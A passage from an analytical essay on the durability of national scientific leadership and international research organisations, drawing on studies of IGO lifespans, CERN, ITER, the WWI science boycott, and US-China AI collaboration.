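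The American lead probably survived these cuts because researchers had other sources of funding. The National Science Foundation, the Navy and the National Institutes of Health all paid for AI research, as did companies such as IBM and AT&T. In the 1970s, while the military was losing interest, the National Institutes of Health paid for a computer at Stanford that scientists across the country used to develop medical AI. In Britain, by contrast, one council cut its funding because of one review, and most of the field lost its income. This closely resembles Ben-David's contrast between competing institutions and central control. But the United States was also much richer, and a single comparison can't separate the effects of the two advantages.

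### Who leads now

The American lead in science was unusually large at first. In 1945 the United States had a new and growing research system, while most other industrial countries had to rebuild theirs. *The Shifting Landscape of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this a historical anomaly. The rest of the world soon began to catch up. *Scaling Scientometrics* (2021) calculates the average location of the world's research, weighted by output. This location moved towards the United States in the first half of the twentieth century but began moving back towards Europe in 1945, about when most people would say American dominance began.

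China has risen much faster than Europe recovered. China published 8.4 percent of the world's scientific papers in 2006, according to *Is the United States losing ground in science?* (2009). By 2022 its share was about 27 percent and the American share about 14 percent, according to NCSES, though the two sources use different databases. Measured by papers alone, China has passed Yuasa's threshold in AI and in science generally, and the United States has fallen below it. Wagner's figures suggest the gap has widened since, because China's output grew by almost 12 percent a year between 2018 and 2025.

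Yuasa counted notable results, however, and citations are a closer substitute for those. According to Mattmiller, American researchers contributed to more than half of the most cited 1 percent of papers as late as 2008. In 2022, American papers were still more likely to be highly cited, but China published so many more papers that it had roughly one and a half times as many highly cited ones.

Citations within a single field can show a similar pattern over a longer period. In fundamental physics, the American share fell from 70 percent around 1950 to 25 percent by 2018, according to *Biblioranking fundamental physics* (2018). The United States still led the field, but its share was right at the threshold where Yuasa would have stopped calling it a centre.

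American companies still build most of the strongest AI models, with Chinese companies some months behind. By that measure the centre of AI is the United States, although by number of papers it is China. Hollingsworth and his colleagues predicted in 2008 that no single superpower would replace the United States, because good research centres were spreading worldwide. That looks fairly accurate for science as a whole, but hardly accurate for frontier AI, where two countries are far ahead of the rest.

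### Who leads the joint teams

China has also gained influence inside international collaborations. *China's Rising Leadership in Global Science* (Wu, Esposito and Evans, 2024) examined almost 6 million papers co-written by scientists in two countries or regions. It used a machine-learning model, based on authors' statements of who did what, to estimate who had led the work. In teams of Chinese and American scientists, the share of leaders who worked in China rose from 30 percent in 2010 to 45 percent in 2023, or about 1.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, the two countries would be level in 2027 or 2028. In AI, they are forecast to be level before 2030.

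But China could gain leaders simply by having more people in the teams. Wu and colleagues therefore subtracted each country's share of the supporting authors from its share of the leaders. If China supplied 45 percent of the leaders and 55 percent of the supporters, its score would be minus 10 points. If the trend continued in a straight line, the two countries would not draw level on this measure until after 2087. A forecast sixty years ahead is very unreliable, but the result shows that a Chinese scientist in a joint team is still less likely to lead it than an American one.

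The data end in 2023, and a rising share of team leaders matters less if there are fewer joint teams to lead. American scientists are becoming less central as partners for other countries too. Chemistry World's *US influence on international research partnerships in decline* reports that analysts at the data company Clarivate found the United States "appears in decline as a research partner", while scientists elsewhere are forming ties with one another more quickly. This is roughly what we would expect on the self-organising view of science, although it has happened while the United States was still taking part.

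China is meanwhile investing in future partners. Its education ministry budgeted about $4.5 billion between 2012 and 2024 for foreign students to study in China, and a growing share of those students came from South Asia and Africa. Chinese officials are copying the United States, which built much of its own lead by attracting researchers from abroad.

### American grants and visas

The United States has recently made that method harder to use. The number of Chinese students at American universities had already fallen from 373,000 in 2019–20 to 289,000 in 2022–23, partly because of the pandemic. In spring 2025 the Trump administration stopped scheduling new student visa interviews for about three weeks and announced that it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students. In September it began requiring a $100,000 payment for many new applications for the H-1B, the main work visa for skilled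 foreigners, with no general exemption for universities. American colleges surveyed by the Institute of International Education reported 17 percent fewer new foreign students that autumn.

The administration also cancelled many research grants in 2025 and proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. But the budget Congress passed in January 2026 cut the agency's funding by only a few percent, which suggests that even the leading country's government can struggle to dismantle its research system quickly.

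If Waldinger's results are a guide, the visa policies could do more lasting damage than a temporary budget cut. Laboratories can buy equipment again once the money returns, but a student who has settled in Toronto or Shanghai may never come to the United States. The comparison is imperfect because the Nazi regime expelled established scientists, including some of the best in the world, while American visa rules mostly affect people at the start of their careers, and most foreign students still get in. Grant cuts can also drive people away, as happened in Britain after the Lighthill report. Any harm will take time to appear, since someone refused a doctoral place in 2025 might not have led important research until the late 2030s. The American lead in AI systems could therefore look secure for years after the country began losing the people it needs to keep it.

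## How long international scientific organisations have lasted

Yuasa's count gives only four completed national leads. The record of international organisations is much fuller, because researchers have listed almost every one that governments founded, including the failures. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) found that 218 of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist by 2015, although political scientists had long assumed that such bodies hardly ever close.

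Those 218 had lasted an average of 23 years. About a fifth ended in their first decade, and half within two decades. But 11 of the 24 intergovernmental organisations founded before 1900 were still operating in 2015.

The average of 23 years understates how long a new IGO is likely to last because it leaves out organisations that still exist, just as the average for closed laboratories did in the earlier example. The error is large because governments founded most IGOs after 1945. An IGO founded in 1990 could be included in the 2015 average only if it had closed by the age of 25. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, included organisations that still existed in a sample of 150 and estimated a median lifespan of about 65 years.

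### What counts as a death

Members formally dissolved 58 of the 218 organisations. Another 48 faded away, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni defines as showing no activity for ten years. But 61 gave way to a successor, as the League of Nations did to the United Nations, and 40 merged with or became part of another organisation. In those cases, governments often kept working together on much the same problems. Excluding successions and mergers leaves 117 deaths, or about 21 percent of all the IGOs.

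The European Space Agency shows why it is difficult to count how many organisations have died. In the 1960s, European governments set up one organisation to build rockets and another to build research satellites. The satellites worked, but the rocket never put one into orbit. In 1975 the two organisations merged to form the Agency. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni includes this merger in her total of deaths. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, count neither organisation as dead, because the work continued.

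Their approach is better for judging whether European cooperation in space lasted. The European Space Agency's Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979, succeeded where the earlier European rocket had failed. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count is also informative, because governments had decided that the original arrangement wasn't working.

The definition matters especially for science, because technical and scientific IGOs are more likely than other kinds to end in a succession or merger, while security and economic IGOs more often dissolve or fade away. This partly fits Keohane's prediction that regimes evolve rather than die. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also concludes that governments have repeatedly been willing to start again despite the effort involved, which fits Keohane's theory less well.

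An organisation can also survive while doing very little. The political scientist Julia Gray, who studied international economic organisations, calls such bodies "zombies". Some later revive. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped holding meetings in 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn as president, and resumed them in 2012 after the Arab Spring. It counts as having died and then revived under the ten-year rule.

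Eilstrup-Sangiovanni accepts that some surviving intergovernmental organisations (IGOs) are barely active, but considers it nearly impossible to measure the activity of every IGO over two centuries. Her 39 percent death rate overstates failed cooperation by counting reorganisations as deaths, and understates it by counting inactive organisations as alive. It is unclear how far the two errors cancel out.

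### Which organisations last

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also found that each additional member of an IGO was associated with a hazard about 3 percent lower, so an organisation with ten more members than another had a hazard about 27 percent lower. She warns that the causation may run the other way, since successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them.

Survival also varied with an organisation's purpose. Technical and scientific IGOs were about 40 percent less likely than economic ones to die in a given year. If successions and mergers don't count as deaths, the gap grows to 53 percent, and security organisations were 79 percent more likely to die than economic ones. On this stricter count, a technical body is about a quarter as likely as a security body to die in a given year.

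Her explanation is that technical cooperation is useful to everyone and rarely touches a country's vital interests, whereas an alliance may lose its purpose when the balance of power shifts. An AI organisation could fall into either group. Agreeing on how to test models seems like technical work, but governments that think AI will decide wars may treat the organisation as a security matter.

By 2015, 28 percent of global organisations had failed, compared with 41 percent of regional ones. European organisations had a hazard of failure about seven times that of global ones, but the difference is not statistically significant when successions and mergers aren't counted as failures. Much of the high European failure rate may therefore come from governments reorganising their joint institutions.

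Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also reports that IGOs open to any state outlast those that restrict membership. But in her regression, restricted organisations have a lower risk of ending once region and the other factors are held constant. Nearly all open IGOs are also global, so the data can't easily separate the effect of openness from that of global scope. Large, worldwide organisations do last longer, but it is uncertain whether openness itself helps.

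Of the 47 IGOs that existed when the First World War began, 16 ceased to exist during the war or the decade after it. Only 2 of the 19 technical organisations did so, compared with both security organisations and 9 of the 12 European regional ones. The 31 survivors had an average of 14 members in 1914, twice the average for the others. The survivors included the International Telecommunication Union, the Universal Postal Union and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. Fourteen of the 31 still existed about a century later.

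A technical purpose did not always keep an organisation going. In 1902, governments founded a secretariat to standardise the names of drugs. It still had only nine members when the First World War made travel difficult and reduced its funding, and its work soon stopped. Other bodies resumed the task between the wars, and the World Health Organization carried it out after 1948.

Both studies find that organisations' risk of ending is highest when they are young. Debre and Dijkstra find that the risk levels off somewhat at around 40 years, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni at about 50. An old organisation is therefore more likely to last than a new one, but its age may not be the reason.

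Suppose half of all new organisations have a 5 percent chance of closing each year and the other half have a 1 percent chance. The average annual risk starts at 3 percent. After 40 years, about 13 percent of the first group and 67 percent of the second remain, and their average risk is about 1.6 percent. The average falls because most of the high-risk organisations have closed, although no organisation has become any safer, so a new high-risk organisation would gain little from age alone.

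Debre and Dijkstra found that a large staff was the best protection against an organisation coming to an end. After 1945, organisations with more than 50 people in their secretariats had about a tenth of the risk of ending at any given time that smaller ones had. Officials can help members reach compromises, find new work for the organisation or look for other sources of money. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency lobbied other governments to give more. Treaty clauses that let members adapt an organisation to new circumstances had no clear effect on survival, although governments include them to help organisations last.

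Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers were for organisations that had failed. If the literature on an organisation gave no sign of a sizeable staff, they classified it as small. This could make small organisations look more fragile than they were.

Only four large organisations in the sample closed. Three closed because of major upheavals: German rearmament for the Rhineland Commission, the Second World War for the League of Nations, and the end of the Cold War for the Soviet bloc's economic council. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, promoted computing in developing countries. It closed because its field was changing quickly and UNESCO was competing with it, and an AI organisation could easily face both problems.

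### When a powerful member leaves

If cooperation depends on a leader, the departure of the dominant state should be the greatest danger to a joint institution. States announced more than 400 withdrawals from international organisations between 1913 and 2022. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, found that only 7 percent of organisations that died had ever had a member withdraw. After about 40 percent of withdrawals, the state later rejoined.

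In an earlier draft, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas looked at withdrawals by regional hegemons, such as Brazil in South America and the United States in North America. They counted 39 organisation-years (one organisation in one year) with such a withdrawal, and only two of the affected organisations later died. They also found that an organisation's hazard of dying roughly tripled when a third of its members left.

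The published article no longer finds a clear effect when many members leave. If a third of the members leave, its estimates are compatible with a hazard anywhere from about a third as high to 11 times as high. One reason for the change may be that the article drops two very small organisations. An IGO must by definition have at least three members, so a small one dies when several leave. CENTO, a Cold War alliance, died in 1979, the year three of its members withdrew.

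The article also examines a broader group of economically powerful states in place of regional hegemons, which includes any of an organisation's three largest economies. Such states left 51 organisations, of which 44 survived, five died, and two presumably merged or had successors. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that the exit of a powerful state is associated with longer survival, perhaps because it prompts reform or brings the remaining members together.

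That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The estimated hazard falls almost to zero in the year after a powerful state leaves, almost certainly because no organisation in the data died in that year. But only about 0.7 percent of organisations die in any given year. At that rate, 100 exits by powerful states would be followed by an average of less than one death within a year, and there would be about an even chance of none.

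The figure of five deaths among 51 organisations covers a longer period but leaves out organisations that died young, because an organisation must survive long enough for a powerful member to leave it. Powerful states may also prefer to join strong organisations. The study controls for the number of members but not for the size of the secretariat, which mattered most in Debre and Dijkstra's results.

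The departure of a founding member was more worrying, since it made an organisation about five times as likely as usual to end within a year. There were only 74 such departures, so even a fivefold increase amounts to two or three organisations ending in the following year. Members can also leave because an organisation is already in decline. The United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, stayed out of its new agreement in 1982. New technology had reduced demand for tin, and countries outside the Council were producing too much of it, so the Council, which dissolved in 1990, would have been in trouble even if both had stayed.

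The United States withdrew from 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011. None of them shut down, and it later rejoined six. One of those six was the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which coordinates marine research. The United States announced its departure in 1919 and returned in 1971, so the Council operated without it for about half a century.

Organisations that survive may still have to make painful cuts. When the United States left the UN's industrial development organisation in the 1990s, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, and Denmark and Switzerland pledged substantial extra contributions. The United States never rejoined, but Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms.

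Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found some evidence that organisations last longer if a state that left later returns. This correlation arises partly because a state can only rejoin an organisation that still exists.

The main analysis ends in 2014, and an extension to 2020 gives similar results. Neither covers the recent American departures. In February 2025, Trump ordered a review of all US memberships in international organisations (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). Eleven months later, he ordered the country to leave 66 bodies.

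In the past, the United States left one or two organisations at a time, so a few willing governments could replace the lost funding. Now dozens of organisations may be asking the same governments for money at once. The historical record suggests that most of the large ones will survive, but it is little help in predicting how much work they will be able to do.

### Comparing organisations with national leads

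Yuasa's four completed leads lasted an average of 78 years, more than three times the 23-year average for the IGOs that died. But this is an unfair way to compare the durability of national leadership and international cooperation. A country enters Yuasa's list only after producing a quarter of the world's notable results, whereas an IGO enters Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's as soon as governments create it, even if it never achieves anything.

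To treat international organisations and national leadership alike, we could count every country that has tried to lead a science, including attempts such as Japan's Fifth Generation project that never produced a lead. The average length of national leadership would then be much shorter. Or we could count only the organisations that became important in their fields, which would raise their average lifespan.

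It is better to compare national leads and international organisations by their hazard, the chance that one ends in a given year. Yuasa's leads have a hazard of about 1 percent a year. If that rate were constant, half of them would end within about 72 years. Debre and Dijkstra's median for organisations is close to that, at 65 years, counting mergers and successions as endings. If those are excluded, the hazard for organisations is about 0.7 percent a year, slightly lower than for leads.

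These figures are too close to show whether international organisations or national leads last longer, especially since the plausible range for leads is 0.3 to 2.5 percent. Counting successions as endings is probably fairer, because a national lead also usually ends when another country takes over.

The 11 surviving organisations founded before 1900 had all lasted at least 115 years by 2015, longer than any completed period of leadership by a single country. The longest of those, Germany's, lasted 110 years. But many of these organisations set standards or deliver services, such as international post, rather than carry out research. A joint laboratory depends on governments continuing to pay for expensive equipment, so the record of large scientific projects may be more relevant.

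### Large projects, joint and national

The table compares four international projects with the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that the United States began building in Texas.

| Project | Who paid | What happened when support ended | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN (since 1954) | Member states, according to national income | Yugoslavia left in 1961; Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983 | Many discoveries, including the Higgs boson in 2012 |
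| Super Collider (cancelled in 1993) | Almost entirely the United States | Congress ended it after about $2 billion of spending | About 23 km of tunnel, but no experiments |
| International Space Station (crewed since 2000) | Each partner pays for its own part, the United States most | No partner has left so far | More than two decades of research in orbit |
| ITER, a fusion reactor in France (proposed in 1985) | The EU about 45 percent and six others about 9 percent each | The United States left in the late 1990s and returned in 2003 | No fusion experiments yet |
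| IIASA, a research institute near Vienna (since 1972) | National academies and similar bodies | The main American and British academies left in 1982 | Models that helped governments agree to cut acid rain |

The Super Collider would have been about three times as powerful as the machine later used to find the Higgs boson. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion in 1993. The US government had hoped for large contributions from abroad, above all from Japan, but received almost nothing. Other countries had little reason to pay for a machine that the United States had already designed, placed in Texas and presented as a way to recover its lead in particle physics.

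In June 1993 the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the space station. The next day it voted 280 to 150 to stop the Super Collider, and Congress ended that project in October. Europe, Japan and Canada were already partners in the station, and Russia joined soon afterwards. The following year the House voted by a comfortable margin to keep the station.

Foreign partners probably helped to save the space station, since cancelling it would have meant breaking promises to allies and later to Russia. But the station also provided work for companies in many states, while most of the Super Collider's jobs were in Texas. National projects can also last. The Tevatron, an American accelerator near Chicago, ran from 1983 to 2011.

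CERN, a joint laboratory, approved its own large collider in 1994. Reusing the tunnel from an earlier machine made it much cheaper than the Super Collider. The United States, the leading country in the field, had tried to do this work alone, but in 1997 it agreed to contribute $531 million to CERN's collider, mostly in equipment, and many American physicists moved their research there.

CERN is also hard for any one government to close because its members share the funding. Germany, the largest contributor, pays only about a fifth of the budget. A government that leaves saves its own contribution, but its physicists lose much of their influence over the laboratory. In 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would leave to save money. Physicists protested, and the chancellor reversed the decision within two weeks. This record helps explain why people who want a joint AI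 laboratory often call it a "CERN for AI".

ITER is a less encouraging model. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a joint fusion project to Ronald Reagan in 1985, and the Soviet Union, the United States, Europe and Japan designed it together. When the United States left in the late 1990s, the others continued with a smaller machine at roughly half the cost. Several of the remaining governments still had strong fusion programmes of their own.

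The ITER agreement, which the seven members signed in 2006, makes leaving difficult. No member could withdraw in the first ten years, and the EU, as host, cannot withdraw at all. A member that leaves still owes its share of the construction costs. Members contribute mostly by making parts at home, so much of their spending goes to their own companies.

These rules help keep ITER going, but dividing the work among so many countries has also made it slow. Parts made on different continents have to fit together, and defects in some of the largest ones needed long repairs. The first plan had the reactor starting up in 2016. In 2024 the project moved the start of research to 2034. In 2022, while ITER was still under construction, an American national laboratory used lasers to produce a fusion reaction that released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the fuel, although the two machines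 have different purposes.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis lost its leading Western member for political reasons. The United States and the Soviet Union had helped found it in 1972 so that scientists from both sides of the Cold War could study shared problems such as energy and pollution, and the two countries paid the largest shares of its budget. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration stopped the American funding, and the US National Academy of Sciences withdrew.

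IIASA's members were scientific organisations, not governments, so the American Academy of Arts and Sciences was able to fill the empty American place, using private money. The institute went on to build a computer model of acid rain in Europe, which governments used to negotiate a 1994 agreement on sulphur emissions. IIASA mainly needed researchers and a modest budget. The same arrangement would not work for a body that needs a government's signature or more money than private donors can provide.

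Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 strained three of these projects. Russia had never been a member of CERN, but its institutes had helped build the collider and its detectors. CERN's member states chose not to renew the agreements with Russia, which expired in November 2024. About 500 researchers linked to Russian institutes lost access to CERN, although CERN kept its agreement with an international nuclear research institute near Moscow whose largest member is Russia. CERN had to find other suppliers and money for equipment Russia had promised, but it kept running the collider.

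Russia stayed in both ITER and the space station. It delivered a large magnet to ITER in early 2023, and its cosmonauts kept flying with American astronauts. In July 2022 the head of its space agency said that Russia would leave the station after 2024, but the following year Russia agreed to stay until 2028. The station's agreement lets a partner withdraw with a year's notice, so legal obligations don't explain why Russia stayed. American solar panels provide most of the station's electricity, Russian engines provide much of the thrust that keeps it in orbit, and neither side could have replaced the other's part quickly.

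## What happens to research ties when states fall out

Most research ties lack the mutual dependence that kept Russia and its Western partners together on the space station. If two chemists in hostile countries stop writing to each other, neither government would notice a loss that year. The best evidence on what scientists lose comes from the First World War and its aftermath, when those in the leading countries stopped working together for about twelve years.

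### The boycott of German science

Before the First World War, scientists routinely read the work of colleagues in other countries and met them in person. They held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, and the Royal Society in London coordinated a catalogue of almost every new scientific paper. Germany was central to much of this work, and its scientists had won more than 40 percent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry.

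In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, 14 of them Nobel laureates in science, publicly supported their army's conduct in Belgium, including the killing of civilians. Allied scientists still resented this after the war, and they founded an International Research Council that excluded Germany and its wartime allies. In 1922 they voted down a proposal from neutral countries to admit the excluded nations. Germans could not attend any international conference in 1919, and organisers still shut them out of about half in the mid-1920s. The boycott ended in June 1926.

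*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures how the First World War disrupted scientific exchange, starting with the stamps Harvard's librarians put on journals when they arrived. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. By 1927 the delay was almost back to normal. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it.

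The three economists then sorted the references in 35,126 papers by whether the cited work came from the author's own country, a friendly foreign country, or outside the author's wartime camp. They counted only references to research from the previous five years. After 1914, the share of references citing work from outside the camp fell by 0.22 relative to the share citing domestic work, which they describe as a decline of about 85 percent.

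That figure doesn't measure the fall in citations of enemy research alone, because the gap between the two shares also grows when scientists cite more research from home. The three shares add up to about 1, and the share for friendly foreign countries fell by 0.07 relative to home. The share for work from outside the camp must therefore have fallen by about 0.12, from roughly 26 percent of references to 14 percent. This drop of about half is severe but well short of a complete break.

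Most of the missing citations probably reflect research that scientists had never seen, rather than a refusal to cite enemy papers. If scientists had been refusing, they should also have stopped citing enemy papers from before the war, which they already knew, but Iaria and colleagues found no such fall. Research in the two camps also grew apart, with the titles of new papers becoming less similar even when chemistry, the field most involved in making weapons, was excluded.

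### What scientists lost

It is harder to show that the loss of foreign research made scientists less productive, because a world war disrupts their work in many other ways. Iaria and colleagues therefore compared fields that had relied on the best foreign research with fields that had relied on the best domestic research. They counted a paper among the best if it ended up in the most cited 1 percent of its field.

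Before the war, 32 percent of American biochemists' citations to leading research went to countries outside their future camp, mainly Germany, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, so if biochemists' output fell much further than biologists', the loss of German research is a likely reason.

After 1914, the biochemists' annual output of papers in leading journals fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. Italian physicists, who had relied on foreign research more than almost anyone, published 55 percent fewer papers than they would have if their field had used only leading research from home. In fields that had depended on research from the other camp, the always tiny chance that a scientist would publish work worthy of a Nobel nomination in a given year fell almost to zero. In absolute terms, the more productive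 half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half.

Several checks support this explanation. The result holds when the economists leave out chemists or control for each country's war deaths. They also collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in unusual numbers.

Scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries also seem to have lost output, about half as much as those who had relied on research from enemy countries, although that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no loss at all. The difference between the two groups is not statistically clear when leading research is defined as the top 1 percent. The study is therefore strong evidence that losing foreign research reduces scientists' output, but weaker evidence on how much of the loss came from hostility between the camps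 rather than the general difficulty of keeping up with foreign work in wartime.

International scientific meetings recovered quickly after the First World War. No German mathematicians attended the international congresses of 1920 and 1924, because they were not invited. In 1928, 106 attended the congress in Bologna, more than from any other country except Italy. The small Solvay conferences in physics had followed a similar pattern. Albert Einstein was the only German invited in 1921 and 1924, and he attended neither, in 1924 because the organisers had not invited his colleagues. Five scientists from the former Central Powers took part in 1927.

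Citations recovered more slowly. The relative decline in references to the other camp was 0.25 during the boycott and still 0.19 in the years after it. Part of this delay comes from the method, since the recent research that a 1927 paper could cite dated from 1923 to 1927, mostly before the boycott ended. But in 1930, scientists in fields that had relied on the other camp's research were also still publishing less than before the war, relative to those who had relied on research from home. The Nazi dismissals began in 1933, so nobody can know how long a full recovery would have taken.

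### Fusion research in the Cold War

The Cold War division lasted much longer. Iaria and colleagues note that publishers in Communist countries rarely translated Western books until the Soviet Union collapsed. Scientists in some narrow fields still stayed in contact, notably in controlled nuclear fusion.

In the early 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each studied fusion reactors in secret. All three found the problem much harder than they had hoped, and a working reactor seemed too distant to be of military use. In 1958 they made most of the research public at a United Nations conference in Geneva.

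In 1968, Soviet physicists under Lev Artsimovich reported that a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak had heated its fuel to about 10 million degrees, far better than comparable Western machines had done. Many Western physicists doubted the measurement, so Artsimovich invited a team from Culham, the British fusion laboratory, which could measure the temperature more reliably with a laser. Soviet troops had just invaded Czechoslovakia, but the British team still went to Moscow with several tonnes of equipment, and in 1969 it confirmed the result. Princeton soon converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak, and most of the world's large fusion projects, including ITER, have since used the design.

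Contact survived partly because each side had something the other needed. The Soviet physicists had the better machine, but their temperature claim convinced few people abroad until someone else had measured it. It also helped that tokamaks were of little use for weapons. Governments kept much laser fusion research secret for decades because its physics is similar to that of a hydrogen bomb. AI is harder to divide into civilian and military research, since the same model can often help both a civilian programmer and a military hacker.

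### The China Initiative

The US government began to break with Chinese science while the two countries were still each other's main research partners. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to combat economic espionage. Prosecutors charged several university scientists, often with hiding Chinese funding or posts rather than stealing secrets. They arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the charges a year later. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

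The National Institutes of Health, which pays for much American medical research, also put pressure on scientists, investigating hundreds of them in 2018, mostly over resources from China. In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues cite a study that found that joint American and Chinese work in the life sciences fell markedly afterwards. Scientists told that study's researchers that they were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. In 2020 China's science ministry told evaluators to give less weight to papers in international journals and encouraged scientists to publish at home.

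Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, followed scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with colleagues in China between 2009 and 2013. They matched 6,926 of these scientists with 13,685 similar ones whose foreign partners were all outside China. Until 2019 the two groups were equally likely to keep publishing. By the end of 2021, 8 percent of those with Chinese partners had stopped publishing, compared with 5 percent of the others. Scientists of Asian descent, whom the researchers identified from their names, made up 56 percent of the group with Chinese partners but 64 percent of the scientists in that group who stopped.

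Scientists with Chinese partners also received 17.5 percent less federal research money a year than they would have if their funding had followed the comparison group's trend. Many responded by changing topics. Li and colleagues compared the journals scientists cited in new papers with those they had cited before, and found that scientists with Chinese partners began to diverge from the comparison group in 2019. They mention Chen, who moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics.

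Scientists who changed topics received about as much federal money as similar scientists in the comparison group, while those who kept their old topics received less. But changing topics did not clearly protect scientists of Asian descent or early-career scientists. In the most sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology and electronics, it was associated with even larger losses.

These comparisons can't separate the effect of the China Initiative from the effects of other events at the time. China closed its borders in early 2020 and kept them largely closed for almost three years, which must have disrupted work with Chinese partners more than work with most others. The change in topics began before the pandemic, so the pandemic can't be the whole explanation. Scientists who were good at winning grants may also have found it easier to change topics, so the change itself may not have protected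 their funding.

Li and colleagues did not measure whether these scientists dropped their Chinese partners. The economist Philippe Aghion and his co-authors followed researchers in China who had worked with Americans before 2018. After the China Initiative began, these researchers wrote fewer of their papers with Americans, and the average quality of both their publications and their co-authors fell. The most productive researchers suffered more, as in the boycott of the 1920s, and so did those in fields where the United States was dominant. The researchers in China also turned towards more basic research. Scientists in both countries kept working, but many changed their research problems or their collaborators.

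### Why China's international share fell

The share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors also fell after 2018. Wagner attributes the fall mostly to faster growth in domestic output, which can lower the share even without political pressure. If scientists worldwide chose partners at random, those in a country with 10 percent of the world's scientists would choose foreigners 90 percent of the time. If the country's share of scientists grew to 30 percent, that figure would fall to 70 percent, although nobody had become less willing to work with foreigners.

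Chinese researchers also had better potential partners at home. By Wagner's figures, China's domestic papers in 2018 received about 15 percent fewer citations than the world average for their field and year. They had reached the average by about 2025, although the latest figures are provisional. Papers with foreign co-authors were cited 72 to 86 percent more than the average between 2018 and 2022, so Chinese scientists still had a reason to look abroad.

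Wagner found that the international share fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, materials science, physics and engineering, but by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. If American security policy had caused most of the fall, the first group should have fallen more, because those fields have military uses. She concludes that scientists kept the ties that were most valuable to their research and let weaker ones go. In a preliminary sample of computer science papers, words related to security became more common worldwide after 2018 but less common among authors in China, who may have been describing similar work more cautiously.

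However, Wagner's figures combine partners from every country. If a computer scientist in Beijing replaces a colleague in California with one in Singapore, China's international share stays the same. So a steady share in computer science doesn't rule out a large loss of American ties. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* linked a recent fall in machine learning's international share to China and the United States. Wagner also says her data can't show which changes policy caused.

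### AI papers by American and Chinese co-authors

Joint AI research between the United States and China depends heavily on people who have worked in both countries. AlShebli and colleagues tracked about 363,000 AI scientists and 5.4 million papers from 2000 to 2021. Each country was the other's largest source of incoming AI scientists. More than 95 percent of those who moved in either direction had Asian ancestry, judging by their names.

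Scientists who had moved from the United States to China wrote 54 percent of their later papers with someone in the United States, compared with 3 percent for similar scientists in China who had not made that move. Scientists who had moved from China to the United States wrote 42 percent of their later papers with someone in China, compared with 1.5 percent for similar scientists who had not moved. Some of these ties lasted. Among scientists who moved to China, the share of papers with American co-authors fell from 57 percent just after the move to about 36 percent a decade later. Among those who moved to the United States, the share with Chinese co-authors rose slightly, from 45 to 51 percent.

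A visa refusal can reduce joint research years later, even if neither government restricts joint papers. A single refusal may also prevent many papers, because each researcher who moves brings connections to former colleagues.

AlShebli and colleagues also tested whether joint papers have more influence. They classed papers as American-led or Chinese-led by the country of the last-named author, who usually heads the laboratory. They matched each American-led paper that had a Chinese co-author with American-led papers that had none, from the same year and institution and with the same team size. They did the same for Chinese-led papers, then counted citations over the next two years.

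Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations throughout the period. American-led papers with Chinese co-authors had no citation advantage in the 2000s but received significantly more citations in the last five years of the data. The advantage was greater in AI than in seven other areas of computer science. The change for American-led papers fits China's rise, since American laboratories had more to gain from Chinese partners once Chinese research had improved.

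But scientists choose their partners, which makes the result hard to interpret. A professor with an exciting idea can recruit a good colleague abroad more easily than one with a dull idea, so joint papers might do better even if the foreign colleague contributed nothing. Matching by institution doesn't solve this, because every department has both exciting and dull projects. The researchers also compared papers with the same last author and got similar results. This comparison controls for differences between professors, but not for differences among one professor's projects.

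A joint paper also has a ready audience in two countries, which could raise its citations whatever its quality. AlShebli and colleagues still found an advantage after excluding citations from the leading author's own country, but their count included citations from the partner's country. Conference decisions are better evidence because reviewers don't see the authors' names, and joint papers were more likely to appear at five top AI conferences. Joint papers are therefore probably better on average, but the study can't show how good the papers prevented by political pressure would have been.

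AlShebli and colleagues suggest that the United States may have more to lose than China from a break in research ties, although they call this analysis exploratory. American researchers produced their most cited AI papers with Chinese partners, but Chinese researchers did better with partners in India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada than with Americans. The data end before the chatbot boom and leave out papers in Chinese.

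### Sanctions at conferences and journals

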